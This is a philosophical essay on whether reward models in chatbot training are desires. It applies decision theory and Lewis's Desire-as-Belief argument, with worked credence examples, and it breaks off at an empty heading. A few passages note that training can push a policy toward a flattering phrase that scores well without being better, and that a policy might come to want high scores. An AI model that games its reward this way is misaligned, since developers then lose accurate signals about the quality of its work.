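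*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* uses "desire" for anything that leads an agent to choose one available action over another, provided that it is a working part of the agent's cognition and not just a convenient description. The reward model in best-of-n selection fits this well if we count the policy, the reward model and the selecting program as one agent. The value network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo is similar. It evaluates possible future positions during play, and Butlin notes in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that this makes the program more likely to choose moves that lead to the better ones, with no reward signal or learning needed at the time.

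Still, best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.2 lead to the same picks as scores of 0.51 and 0.49. Jeffrey's V, the desirability function in his decision theory, also measures how much better one outcome is than another, because an agent needs that information to weigh a gamble.

People who ask what a chatbot wants probably mean the policy. Of the systems that might have the reward model as a desire, the policy is the weakest candidate. The trained policy normally runs without the reward model. Even during training, the score arrives too late to be part of the policy's deliberation. Butlin quotes the remark "Models don't see reward" on this point. The score affects the network's parameters only after the network has processed the prompt and responded.

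*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* illustrates how an evaluator can shape desires without being a desire itself. In its thought experiment, an agent starts with no desires, and a demon can edit them. If the agent's desires give an outcome 10 points but the reward signal for it is −5, the demon adjusts the desires to shrink the gap. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it may just adjust the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about. Together they form a system that maximizes reward, but the agent herself pursues whatever desires the demon has left her with.

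Those desires need not be for reward. A child learns early that candy predicts a particular reward, and may learn much later that certain brain signals predict the same reward. By then, the desire for candy already predicts the reward well, so the demon has no error to correct, and the child goes on wanting candy. The essay is about agents with a separate, learned component for evaluating plans, and a chatbot's policy may have no such component. But if we apply its account to RLHF, the reward model is part of the process that corrects the policy's desires, like the demon, rather than one of those desires.

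Some alignment researchers argue for a similar conclusion about policies without such a component. In their view, the score is a number in a rule for changing the policy's parameters, and it strengthens whatever processing led to a high-scoring response. If the policy recalled some physics to answer the scattering question, training strengthens the recall of physics. It strengthens an interest in scores only if the processing had something to do with scores. Training does select for policies that score well, but this doesn't show that those policies care about scores, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with scoring well. Evolution, similarly, selected for leaving descendants without producing people who care about that above all else.

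This argument shows that a policy need not want high scores, but it still might. Chatbot policies start out as language models already trained on text about rewards and graders, so some of their processing may concern scores from the beginning, and further training can also strengthen that processing. We need experiments to find out what policies actually come to pursue.

In a weaker sense, a fully trained policy does take on the reward model's preferences. In the example with β = 1, training moves the odds of the scattering answer from 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to 0.24/0.14, or 1.71. The odds rise by a factor of 4, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386, which is the gap between the two scores. Anyone who knows β and the policies before and after training can recover every such gap from behaviour. So the best policy behaves as if it wanted what the reward model scores highly, to the degree set by those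 gaps. But a policy that cared about physics, one that cared about approval and one that cared about nothing could all produce the same probabilities on these prompts.

### Desire as what drives learning

A reward model has a stronger claim to be a desire under a theory that starts from learning instead of action. Timothy Schroeder proposed such a theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. Part of its appeal is that a tendency to act doesn't seem to be enough for desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across. The man gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it, and it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on.

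According to Arpaly and Schroeder, to desire something is to constitute it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a specific kind of learning. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) retells their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to take that step again, and he desired the smile or what it stands for. The desire is the standing arrangement that produces the signal, and it persists between signals, as the wiring between a switch and a bulb is there even when the light is off.

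A reward model fits this description closely during policy training. The learning signal is the advantage, which is a response's score minus the policy's average score. In the first version of the sky example, where the scattering answer scored 0.8, training raised the average from 0.5 to 0.74, so that answer's advantage fell from 0.3 to 0.06. The signal shrinks as the policy learns to give high-scoring answers, but the scattering answer's score stays at 0.8.

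The theory also covers the case where the training code reverses the sign, turning high scores into negative learning signals. The scattering answer then counts as a punishment, although the reward model is the same. So the desire would be the reward model together with its connection to the learning rule, including the sign. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* applies Schroeder's theory to systems in which one component acts and another evaluates, and concludes that they can plausibly have desires.

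A drawback is that a chatbot would lose these desires when its developer disconnected the reward model, even though it went on behaving as before. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning can have goals because they learn to produce outputs for the sake of what those outputs make possible later. Systems trained by supervised learning, such as image classifiers, only learn to match each input with the correct output, so they have a function, as a heart does, but no goals. A reward model learns from labelled comparisons, so it belongs with the image classifiers, while the policy is trained in the way that gives rise to goals. (A chatbot that gives one response and receives one score is a borderline case, but each word it writes does affect which words can sensibly follow.) Butlin's argument doesn't rule out that a reward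 model is a desire, because a desire needn't have goals of its own. But it does suggest that a trained chatbot would keep its goals after the reward model was disconnected.

A review of *Three Faces of Desire* raises the problem that "reward" ordinarily means getting something one wants, but technically means whatever reinforces behaviour. The book's theory needs the two to be the same, since otherwise we could learn nothing about desire from a theory of reinforcement. In animals, they tend to go together. Engineers chose the word for reward models, and a number that changes a network's parameters is a reward in the technical sense whether or not anyone gets what they want.

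Pober accepts the link between desire and reward, but holds that we desire what our reward system predicts will be rewarding, not what turns out to be rewarding when we get it. His example is Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the thought of them. She tries some out of politeness and loves them. On the original theory, she seems to have desired them all along, since her reward system was already set up to respond to them.

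Suppose the policy never writes a particular excellent answer during RLHF. The reward model would have scored it highly, but the policy learns nothing from it. The original theory implies that the system desires this answer, while Pober's implies that it doesn't, just as Marge didn't desire frog legs before dinner. His version fits better with how we explain behaviour, because a score the reward model never gave explains nothing that the policy does. But it also places the desire in whatever part of the system anticipates the score, rather than in the reward model.

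### Reward as evidence of value

All of these views take the score as given and concern what it does. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) considers what the score is about. He starts from a puzzle about people. In reinforcement learning, reward is both the signal that drives learning and the quantity that the agent tries to maximize. The first role suits something simple and innate, such as the body's response to sugar. But if that response were also what we ultimately aimed at, science and love would be mere means to it, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that triggered it. The second role suits goals that we acquire, such as proving a theorem or seeing our children flourish. But we presumably learn to have these goals, and if learning needs a target, they can't be the target we started with.

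His solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. The mind tries to maximize this quantity, not the reward signals themselves. He compares them to signals from the retina, which help us judge how far away things are, though our judgments are about the things and not the signals. This explains how reasoning can change what we want without any new reward. For example, a man who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. It also explains why a rational agent wouldn't press the button, because doing so would only produce misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that we discount once we know its source.

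Suppose, for example, that an agent has a credence of 0.5 that an answer is good, and knows that a reward model gives high scores to 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If the answer gets a high score, the agent's credence rises to 0.75. Suppose the agent then learns that the answer contains a flattering phrase, and that 90% of answers with this phrase get a high score whether they are good or bad. Its credence goes back to 0.5, although the score hasn't changed.

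Standard RLHF makes no such correction. The objective J includes the score but not what the score is evidence for, so training pushes just as hard towards the flattering answer. The penalty for drifting from the reference policy partly limits this, but it discourages good departures as well as bad ones. De Font-Reaulx also uses "evidence" differently from Korbak and colleagues. In their account, the score is evidence that determines which responses to give, whereas for de Font-Reaulx it is evidence about what is worth pursuing, and further evidence can overturn it.

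So evidentialism describes the developer better than the policy. A developer who sees the scores rise while the answers get worse will conclude that the scores are misleading and stop the training. For such a developer, the reward model remains a fallible source of information about something else they want, and never becomes a desire. De Font-Reaulx also allows that the approach fails when the evidence is systematically misleading. If basic value lay in healthy eating and the only signal were the taste of sugar, the agent would never learn what was good for it.

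He denies that any of this requires real values in the world. Basic value is whatever quantity plays the right role in an agent's mind, and we could explain the behaviour of someone who pursued holiness even if nothing were holy. But on his view, the states that motivate us are estimates, which can be accurate or inaccurate and which evidence can correct. That brings his view close to the anti-Humean one that a belief about value can function as a desire. A Humean would answer that the agent's target stays fixed whatever the evidence, and that this target is the desire.

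## Why did David Lewis argue that desires cannot be beliefs about what is good?

David Lewis was a Humean, and he set out to refute philosophers who think that a belief about what is good can do the job of a desire. Lewis's *Desire as Belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) begins with a case they might use against him. A university department is choosing between two candidates. Neiss is an old friend of yours, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, if Meane got the job, so a belief seems to have moved you against your desires.

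Lewis answered that desires can be warm or cold. You feel enthusiasm for having Neiss as a colleague and none for hiring the best candidate, but you still want to hire the best candidate. If "desire" covers everything that moves us, his opponent has to say that some desires are beliefs, or at least that some beliefs necessarily come with matching desires. In *Desire as Belief II* (1996), Lewis stated the Humean view in terms of decision theory, saying that our actions serve "our values according to our credences".

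Lewis treated different wordings of his opponent's view as equivalent. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, quote his remark that his opponent could equally well talk about "beliefs that function as if they were desires", or about single states with both roles. So calling a reward model a belief that merely functions as a desire does not exempt it from his argument.

It is less clear whether the view Lewis attacks is anti-Humean. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that a Humean can accept that a rational person's desires ought to match her beliefs about what is good, as long as the two remain separate states. In that case, Lewis's proof is awkward for Humeans too. Lewis would have seen less difference between the Humean and anti-Humean versions because, as Piller explains in *Doing What Is Best*, he thought that the rational relations between mental states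 are part of what makes them beliefs or desires.

The thesis is that V(A) = C(Å). For each proposition A, there must be one proposition Å such that credence in Å equals the desirability of A in every rational state of mind. An agent who satisfies the equation must therefore still satisfy it after learning something new, but Lewis argued that ordinary learning makes the equation fail.

### Jeffrey's formula

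To see what learning does to desirability, we need Jeffrey's formula:

V(A) = Σ V(A and Sᵢ) × C(Sᵢ given A).

Exactly one of the possibilities Sᵢ is true. As in the butter example, desirability is an average weighted by the agent's credence in each possibility given A.

Huw Price, who defended a version of the thesis against Lewis, had a grim example that shows why "given A" matters. A nephew is the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha, and he cares about nothing but money. If she dies this year and there is no recession, he inherits a fortune, which he values at 1. If she dies in a recession, there is nothing to inherit, and he values that at 0. He thinks a recession is as likely as not. But Agatha would hate to die when the markets are down and will try to hang on, so suppose that her chance of dying is 0.1 in a recession and 0.3 otherwise. Then the credence that she dies without a recession is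 0.15, the credence that she dies in one is 0.05, and

V(she dies) = 1 × 0.15/0.20 + 0 × 0.05/0.20 = 0.75.

The nephew's credence that there will be no recession is only 0.5, but Jeffrey's formula takes into account that news of her death would be evidence that the economy was doing well.

Now suppose the news arrives. His credence that there is no recession rises to 0.75, but the desirability of her death was 0.75 already, because the formula used the credences he would have on learning of it. Lewis assumed that this holds in general. Writing V_A for the agent's desirabilities after learning A, the assumption is

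V_A(A) = V(A).

Williams (2010) explains in *Counterfactual desire as belief* why this claim, called Invariance, seems to follow from Jeffrey's formula. Conditionalizing on A a second time doesn't change the weights. If the values of the fully specific possibilities also stay the same, so does their weighted average.

### The proof

Suppose an agent satisfies Desire-as-Belief and then learns A.

1. Before learning A, she has V(A) = C(Å), by Desire-as-Belief.
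2. When she learns A, her credence in Å becomes C(Å given A), by conditionalization.
3. She still satisfies Desire-as-Belief, so V_A(A) = C(Å given A).
4. By Invariance, V_A(A) = V(A).
5. Putting these together, C(Å given A) = V_A(A) = V(A) = C(Å).

The result, C(Å given A) = C(Å), is called Independence. It implies that nothing can be, in Piller's words, "evidence for its own goodness". The nephew's credences violate Independence from the start. For him, Agatha's death is good if and only if there is no recession, so his credence that it would be good is 0.5, but this rises to 0.75 conditional on her death.

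An anti-Humean might reply that rational agents must satisfy Independence. In his second step, Lewis shows that an agent who satisfies it now can stop satisfying it after learning something. Suppose a developer's chatbot has just answered the question of why the sky is blue, but she hasn't seen the answer. Let A be the proposition that the chatbot gave the scattering answer, and Å the proposition that its giving this answer is good. Her credence in A is 0.3, her credence in Å is 0.8, and she regards the two as unrelated, so her credence in both is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

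A colleague who has read the answer and knows some physics then tells her, "Either it gave the scattering answer or it missed a good one." She learns only "A or Å", which rules out the case in which both are false. That case had a credence of 0.14, so conditionalization divides each of the remaining credences by 0.86 to make them add up to 1 again.

| | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
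| A and Å | 0.24 | 0.279 |
| A and not Å | 0.06 | 0.070 |
| Not A and Å | 0.56 | 0.651 |
| Neither | 0.14 | 0 |
| C(Å) | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| C(Å given A) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Her credence in Å rises from 0.80 to 0.93. But C(Å given A) depends only on the first two rows, which have grown by the same factor, so it is still 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. Because the two values now differ, A and Å are no longer independent.

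By Desire-as-Belief, the desirability of the scattering answer is now 0.93. Suppose she then learns that the chatbot did give that answer. This fully explains her colleague's remark, so the remark is no longer evidence that the answer is good, and her credence in Å falls back to 0.8. By Desire-as-Belief, the answer's desirability must also fall to 0.8, but by Invariance it must stay at 0.93, so the two principles contradict each other.

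Other remarks make C(Å given A) and C(Å) differ more. Bradley and List use "not both A and Å", which the colleague might express by saying that if the chatbot gave the scattering answer, it was not a good one. Starting from the first column again, C(Å given A) drops to 0 while C(Å) is still 0.56/0.76 = 0.74. If the colleague says instead that the scattering answer, if the chatbot gave it, was good, then C(Å given A) goes to 1 and C(Å) only to 0.85. Because the two figures can differ this much in either direction, requiring only that desirability be close to credence doesn't help much. Making desirability proportional to credence doesn't help either, because the constant cancels out in line 5. Hájek and Pettit reject both repairs.

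The developer avoids trouble only if she is already certain that the chatbot gave the scattering answer, or certain whether it is good. Williams remarks that if Desire-as-Belief holds only for people who have completely ruled out one of the four cases, the thesis has already failed. He also worries that the proof treats every conditionalization as a rational way to learn something. Perhaps nobody can learn a purely factual proposition and end up with exactly the views about goodness that conditionalization prescribes. This is a serious worry, but saving Desire-as-Belief this way would require another account of how rational people learn, and Lewis thought conditionalization was much better supported than Desire-as-Belief.

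### The earlier proof and degrees of goodness

Lewis's original proof, from 1988, is algebraically harder but relies on a more natural kind of evidence. He assumed that agents may update by Jeffrey conditionalization, a generalization of the ordinary rule for evidence that shifts a credence without making the agent certain. In his example, Frederic discovers that Stanley has been lying to some pirates about being an orphan, a story that had often saved Stanley from their anger. Frederic now expects the pirates to be angry and thinks their anger would be deserved. Suppose instead that he comes to suspect the lie gradually, and give the case some illustrative numbers. If he were certain Stanley was lying, his credence that the pirates will be angry would be 0.9 and he would value their anger at 0.8. If he were certain Stanley was honest, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. Desire-as-Belief then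 requires his credence that their anger would be good to be 0.8 if he is certain of the lie and 0.2 if he is certain of Stanley's honesty. When his credence that Stanley was lying is 0.5, his credence that the anger would be good is also 0.5. But by Jeffrey's formula its desirability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, because the anger would itself be evidence that Stanley had lied. As Frederic's suspicion grows, his credence that the anger would be good rises in a straight line, but its desirability follows a ratio and so rises along a curve. The two can agree throughout only if the evidence leaves either his expectation of anger or his valuation of it unchanged, and here it changes both.

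Lewis's objection also applies if goodness comes in degrees. The equation V(A) = C(Å) represents only how confident the agent is that A is good, not how good A might be. Piller compares this to the difference between being half confident that a telephone works perfectly and being certain that it works half the time. Lewis therefore also considered a version in which the desirability of A is the average of its possible degrees of goodness, weighted by the agent's credence in each. Lines 1 to 5 still hold, and they now entail that learning A can never change how good the agent expects A to be. The nephew example is a counterexample to that as well.

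The proof doesn't depend on what "good" means, either. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* notes that Å could be the proposition that A satisfies the agent's own desires, so the proof also threatens subjectivists. The algebra is also the same if Å is about a labeller's approval. Piller thinks this generality counts against Lewis, because surely even a Humean would say that a rational person wants to do what she believes to be best by her own standards, and a proof that rules this out must have gone wrong. This is a good reason to look for a mistake in the proof, but it doesn't identify one.

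Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggested that an anti-Humean could avoid Lewis's argument by adopting causal decision theory, in which the weights measure what A would bring about instead of what it is evidence for. Agatha's death wouldn't affect the economy, so the nephew would value it at 0.5, which is his credence that it would be good. Lewis was a causal decision theorist about choice, but he thought that Jeffrey's theory correctly measured how desirable something is. Williams argues that this reply fails on several standard versions of causal decision theory. On one of them, an agent who is certain about all the causal facts uses the same weights as in Jeffrey's formula, so the original proof applies to her.

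### The thesis that survives

Lewis observed in 1996 that Desire-as-Belief is equivalent to two claims taken together:

V(A) = C(Å given A), which is Desire-as-Conditional-Belief, and

C(Å given A) = C(Å), which is Independence.

The two claims give V(A) = C(Å) by substitution. Conversely, lines 3 and 4 of the proof yield the first claim, and line 5 yields the second. The table refutes only Independence. Under Desire-as-Conditional-Belief, the desirability of the scattering answer is 0.8 before and after the colleague's remark, and it would still be 0.8 if the developer then learned that the chatbot had given that answer. Desire-as-Conditional-Belief also gives the correct value in the nephew's case, 0.75.

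Price had proposed this thesis as the one anti-Humeans should hold, because he thought we should assess a possible outcome assuming that it is the actual one. Piller objects that the thesis goes wrong for people who believe that ours is the best possible world. They think that whatever happens will be good, so they must give a value of 1 both to rain tomorrow and to no rain. Piller considers this inconsistent. It seems closer to the truth that such people have no reason to prefer either, since they expect the best outcome in both cases.

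Lewis had a different complaint, which was that Desire-as-Conditional-Belief is another thesis in disguise. Imagine an agent who is certain of a fully specific possibility in which A is true. For her, the desirability of A is simply the value of that possibility, and C(Å given A) is either 1 or 0. So Å is true there exactly when the possibility has a value of 1. But the same holds for every other proposition that is true there, which means that in any one possibility, either everything that happens is good or nothing is. The separate propositions about the goodness of this or that no longer do any work, and we can replace them with a single proposition G, which is true in just the possibilities with a value of 1. The thesis becomes

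V(A) = C(G given A).

Lewis called this Desire by Necessity. According to *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017), Lewis took G to mean roughly that something objectively good happens, and he did not try to refute the thesis, which he described as comparatively simple and unproblematic. It fits Jeffrey's theory because it is Jeffrey's formula with every fully specific possibility valued at either 1 or 0.

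Lewis nonetheless called it "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". Campbell explains this by separating two Humean claims. The first is that an agent's beliefs don't fix her desires, and the second is that two rational people with the same evidence and the same starting credences can still want different things. Desire by Necessity contradicts both, because G is the same for everyone. Lewis wanted to refute an opponent who denied only the first, and he apparently didn't think the stronger view was much of a threat. We can add that belief plays a very Humean part in the formula. The agent's beliefs determine how likely she thinks A is to come with G, but evidence never changes the value of G. A Humean could describe such an agent as having one basic desire, for G, and unusually strict views about who must share it.

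Campbell thinks that Lewis dismissed the surviving thesis too quickly. If each agent can have her own G, two people with identical beliefs can want different things. Hájek and Pettit read Lewis as fixing Å once for all agents, and they consider letting it vary between people and each time a person's credences change. Letting Å change with a person's credences blocks the proof, because the developer's Å after the colleague's remark need not be the proposition she started with. Variation between people alone wouldn't block it, since the proof needs only one person whose standard stays the same while she learns. Lewis had anticipated the idea and thought it rescued the thesis too easily. If Å can be any proposition that happens to have the right credence, one can nearly always find a match, and there is no reason to call the result a belief about goodness. Hájek and Pettit reply that some respectable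 theories of value choose Å in a principled way, such as the theory that when I call something good, I am saying that I approve of it.

Campbell also claims to find a flaw in the proof. From Desire-as-Belief, Invariance and Jeffrey's formula, he derives that C(Å) always equals the credence that something good happens given A. Supposing A again would not change that credence, so Independence could never fail, and the table would misdescribe Å. But this saves the thesis only if some proposition can have a credence that always behaves like a conditional one, and Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition can, apart from trivial cases. Campbell replies that this would be a new and controversial argument. Even so, an anti-Humean who follows Campbell must answer Lewis's 1976 impossibility proof instead.

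Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, later showed that Desire by Necessity and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. He treats it as the same thesis that Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, called Desire as Expectation, on which a rational person desires things to the extent of their expected goodness. Broome had argued that this thesis was consistent with decision theory and that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. The two results are compatible, because the formula can be consistent with Jeffrey's theory and still conflict with further conditions. But anyone who retreats from Desire-as-Belief to the conditional thesis still faces a triviality result.

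### Lewis's defence of Invariance

Apart from Invariance, the proof uses only the thesis Lewis is attacking and standard rules for credences, so he needed a reason why his opponent should accept Invariance. He knew the obvious objection that if someone's desires depend on her beliefs about what is good, and learning A changes those beliefs, then learning A could also change how much she desires A.

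Lewis answered by dividing A into subcases specific enough to settle everything relevant. Learning A doesn't alter the weights in Jeffrey's formula, so if the desirability of A changes, the value of at least one of these subcases must have changed. Lewis's subcases settle what is good as well as factual matters, such as what the chatbot wrote and why the sky is blue. If they settled only the factual matters, a change in the developer's opinions about what makes an answer good might well change the values she gave them. But each subcase has a hypothesis about goodness built in, and in valuing the subcase, Lewis wrote, "We just follow the built-in hypothesis." If the scattering answer is the only thing of value in a subcase, she must value that subcase accordingly, even if she privately thinks the answer is worthless.

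Lewis illustrated this by asking how good it would be if pain were the sole good and we were all about to be in excruciating and everlasting pain. He said that he had to call this good, so he valued the case highly. He didn't believe that pain was good, so he gave the case negligible credence, but he insisted that giving a case low credence is different from giving it low value. If Lewis is right, evidence about what is good can only move credence from some subcases to others. The value of each subcase stays the same whatever the agent learns, and Invariance follows. Bradley and List are among those who reject this defence.

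## Is Lewis's invariance assumption true?

Lewis's proof against Desire-as-Belief relies on Invariance, the assumption that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. Lewis took Jeffrey's decision theory as his framework and argued for Invariance within it. But Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, argues that Jeffrey's theory contradicts Invariance.

### When news stops being news

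The argument turns on tautologies, which are propositions that cannot be false, such as "either the shop has butter or it doesn't". Jeffrey's V measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and a tautology is no news at all. Jeffrey therefore gave tautologies a constant desirability, conventionally zero. His averaging formula implies that for any proposition B,

V(tautology) = V(B) × C(B) + V(not B) × C(not B).

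As an agent becomes more confident of B, the second term shrinks and V(B) approaches V(tautology), until the two are equal when she is certain of B. If Invariance also held, learning B would not have changed B's desirability, so B must have been as desirable as a tautology before she learned it. The same goes for anything else she could learn, so she could never prefer one thing to another.

Suppose the man who wants butter has already set out for the shop. With the earlier figures (10 with butter, 2 without, and a credence of 0.75), the average value is 8, so we subtract 8 from every value to put the tautology at zero. As he grows more confident that he will get butter, the average rises and we have to subtract more.

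| Credence in butter | Average | V(butter), tautology at 0 | V(no butter), tautology at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8 | +2 | −6 |
| 0.90 | 9.2 | +0.8 | −7.2 |
| 0.99 | 9.92 | +0.08 | −7.92 |

This fits how we react to news. At 0.99, he would hardly be excited to hear that there was butter, but he would be very disappointed to hear that there was none. Stefánsson and Richard Bradley develop the argument in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* and trace the idea to Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that whoever desires something desires what he does not already have. They add that economists often measure a desire by what someone would give up to satisfy it, and nobody would give up anything to make something true that they already know is true.

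Schwarz gives the best reply in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. In every row of the table, butter is exactly 8 better than no butter, so the man's preferences haven't changed, only the zero of the scale. If we leave the zero where it was, butter is worth 10 throughout and Invariance holds, while the tautology's desirability rises from 8 towards 10. We can keep the values of fully specific possibilities constant or keep the tautology's constant, but not both. Schwarz thinks arguing over which is correct is like arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or in Fahrenheit, and he notes that Jeffrey made much the same point in 1977.

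Ordinary ways of measuring desire don't settle the matter either. Suppose each of two things is worth $5 to you, whether or not you have the other. Once you have one, you would pay $5 for the other, which fits the moving zero. But your happiness at learning that you had the second as well as the first should reflect the full $10, which fits the fixed zero.

Schwarz seems right about desirability in general. But Desire-as-Belief equates desirability with a credence, and nobody can move the zero of a credence. If a defender of the thesis kept the tautology's desirability at 0.5, the developer from the last example would need a credence of exactly 0.5 in the goodness of everything she knew the chatbot had written, from the best answers to the worst. That is absurd, at least if "good" means the same thing throughout. So the thesis requires the fixed scale, and on that scale Invariance holds as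 long as learning doesn't change the values of fully specific possibilities. The argument about tautologies therefore doesn't save Desire-as-Belief by itself, and the remaining question is whether Lewis was right that those values don't change.

### Self-evaluative propositions

Lewis assumed invariance because he thought each fully specific possibility includes a hypothesis about goodness. Bradley and Stefánsson are willing to grant that if it is given that A would be good to degree i, a rational agent should value A at i. But they object to the idea of a possibility that settles everything about goodness.

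To fix the value of the scattering answer, a possibility in which the chatbot gives that answer must specify whether the answer is good. But beliefs might also affect how much the agent values the fact that the answer is good, so the possibility must specify whether that fact is good too, and so on. To end this series, Lewis needs a proposition that includes a claim about its own goodness, of the form "the chatbot gives the scattering answer, this answer is good, …, and it would be good if this entire proposition were true".

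Bradley and Stefánsson call such propositions self-evaluative and point out that self-reference has caused problems in philosophy before. But they don't derive a contradiction from it here, and it isn't obvious that they could. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, Lewis's halo function just pairs each set with another set, and it can also do this for a set with one member.

Their better point is that an anti-Humean doesn't need all these extra propositions. Someone can believe that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without having a view on whether it would be good if that were good. Bradley and List showed how to build this restriction into the mathematics. They treat each possibility as a pair, with one part for the facts and one for the values, and give haloes only to propositions about the facts. Desire-as-Belief still makes sense under this restriction and doesn't require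 Invariance.

This means Lewis failed to show that his opponents must accept Invariance, though it doesn't prove Invariance false. Once the thesis covers only factual propositions, however, it no longer determines how much a rational agent should value a complete combination of facts and values, so his opponents need another account of that.

### Saving Ann, or saving Ann and Bob

Bradley and Stefánsson don't think giving up Invariance saves Desire-as-Belief in its simple form. They offer a separate counterexample, which needs no assumption about learning.

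Suppose you are sailing with your friends Ann and Bob when both fall overboard, and they will drown unless you save them. Your credence that saving Ann would be good is, say, 0.99, and the same goes for Bob. You also think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. According to Desire-as-Belief, the desirability of an act equals your credence that it would be good. Saving Ann therefore has a desirability of 0.99, and saving both should have a desirability of about 1.98. But 1.98 can't be your credence that saving both would be good, because no credence can exceed 1.

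"Twice as desirable" has a definite meaning here. If it is certainly bad for both to drown, that outcome has a desirability of 0. Saving both is then twice as desirable as saving Ann if you are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and a coin toss that saves both or neither. The thesis limits the desirability of saving both to 1, so a 98% chance of saving both, with a 2% chance of saving neither, has a desirability of at most 0.98. You would have to turn that chance down to save Ann for certain. Perhaps someone extremely cautious would do so, but the thesis has the strange implication that every rational person with your credences must.

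A defender could say that your credence should be lower. But if saving both is to be twice as desirable as saving Ann, your credence that saving Ann would be good can't be above 0.5, so you can't be more confident of it than of a coin landing heads. With six friends in the water, it can't be above one in six.

The defender could instead deny that saving both is much better than saving one. If your credences are 0.9 for Ann and 0.95 for both, then saving both is only about 5% more desirable. Yet after pulling Ann out, you would still run considerable risks to reach Bob, and it's hard to see what would be irrational about that. (There may be complications, if for instance Ann and Bob can't stand each other, but they would have to be extreme to make up the difference.)

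Desire-as-Belief fixes the scale of desirability, with the certainly bad at 0 and the certainly good at 1. So its defenders can't object that ratios of desirability are meaningless because the zero is a matter of convention.

The case also counts against Desire-as-Conditional-Belief, the version that survived Lewis's proof, because your credence that saving Ann is good, given that she is saved, is also close to 1. Both versions allow only two levels of goodness, so a single number has to represent both how sure you are that something is good and how good it is.

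### Classifiers that predict approval

Some reward models have this limitation. Suppose a classifier outputs the probability that people will approve of a response, and it gives an adequate answer 0.95 and an excellent one 0.99. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so no answer can score more than about 1.05 times as high as the adequate one, however good it is. If engineers use these probabilities as scores, a policy that starts out giving the two answers equally often and trains with β = 1 should end up giving the excellent one only 51% of the time.

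Engineers can avoid the ceiling by using log odds as the score. A probability of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, whose logarithm is 2.94, and 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1, whose logarithm is 4.60. The best policy would then give the excellent answer 84% of the time. An answer could also score twice as high as the adequate one, since log odds have no upper limit. That score would be 5.89, which corresponds to a probability of 0.997.

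But log odds still measure confidence, though on an unbounded scale. People may approve of a dull, correct answer almost unanimously and disagree about a brilliant one, so the dull one can have higher log odds. A response with an even chance of approval also has log odds of zero, and there is no particular reason to think it has no value.

Bradley–Terry scores have the same weakness, although they too have no ceiling. Suppose 80% of people prefer the scattering answer to the sea answer, so the gap between the scores is 1.39. If 99% prefer the scattering answer to a copy of it with a spelling mistake, that gap is 4.60. By this measure, correcting the spelling improves the answer over three times as much as replacing a false explanation with a true one. The gap reflects how reliably people prefer one response to another, which may differ from how much better it is.

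### Desire as expected goodness

If two levels of goodness are too few, the natural repair is to allow more. Broome's thesis of desire as expected goodness does this:

V(A) = Σ i × C(Gᵢ given A),

where Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Suppose the world is good to degree 0 if both friends drown, 10 if one survives and 20 if both do. You can then be almost certain of the degree of goodness in each case, and saving both still comes out twice as desirable as saving Ann.

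An evaluator that predicts graded ratings could provide this kind of expectation. If it gives a response a 0.7 chance of deserving 4 out of 5 and a 0.3 chance of deserving 2, the response's score is its expected rating, 3.4. If the evaluator is certain that one response deserves 5 and another deserves 4, it scores the first higher, though it is equally confident about both.

The thesis is also very safe, because Jeffrey's formula implies it. If we group the possible worlds by how much the agent values them, the weighted average in Jeffrey's formula becomes the one in Broome's. But because the thesis is so safe, it no longer divides Humeans from their opponents. On Broome's view, they disagree only about what makes a world good, which Humeans think ultimately depends on people's desires. So this use of decision theory doesn't settle whether beliefs can motivate.

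It also raises a puzzle about Invariance. Learning A doesn't change any credence that is already conditional on A, so the right-hand side of Broome's formula stays the same. But if the tautology has a constant desirability, the left-hand side generally changes. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that the worlds at each level must change. In the butter example, the worlds in which the shop has butter are at level +2 when the man's credence is 0.75, and they move to level 0 once he knows it has butter. The order of the worlds from worst to best can still be the same for everyone, and they think an objectivist about value should care only about that order.

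None of this is necessary on Schwarz's fixed scale, where the worlds with butter stay at 10 and the levels keep their contents. Broome's thesis and Invariance are both true on that scale. So we can keep expected goodness on either scale, but people who dislike propositions that change their contents have a reason to prefer the fixed one.

Bradley and Stefánsson also defend a more ambitious thesis that drops the condition "given A" and equates V(A) with Σ i × C(Åᵢ), where Åᵢ is the proposition that A is good to degree i. This is closer to what Lewis's opponents wanted, since it connects desire to unconditional beliefs about the goodness of particular things. But it makes an unconditional credence behave like a conditional one, which Lewis's 1976 result rules out for propositions with fixed contents. Broome had warned against it for that reason. Bradley and Stefánsson can keep the thesis only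 because they let the contents of the goodness propositions shift.

### Goodness that depends on the agent's state of mind

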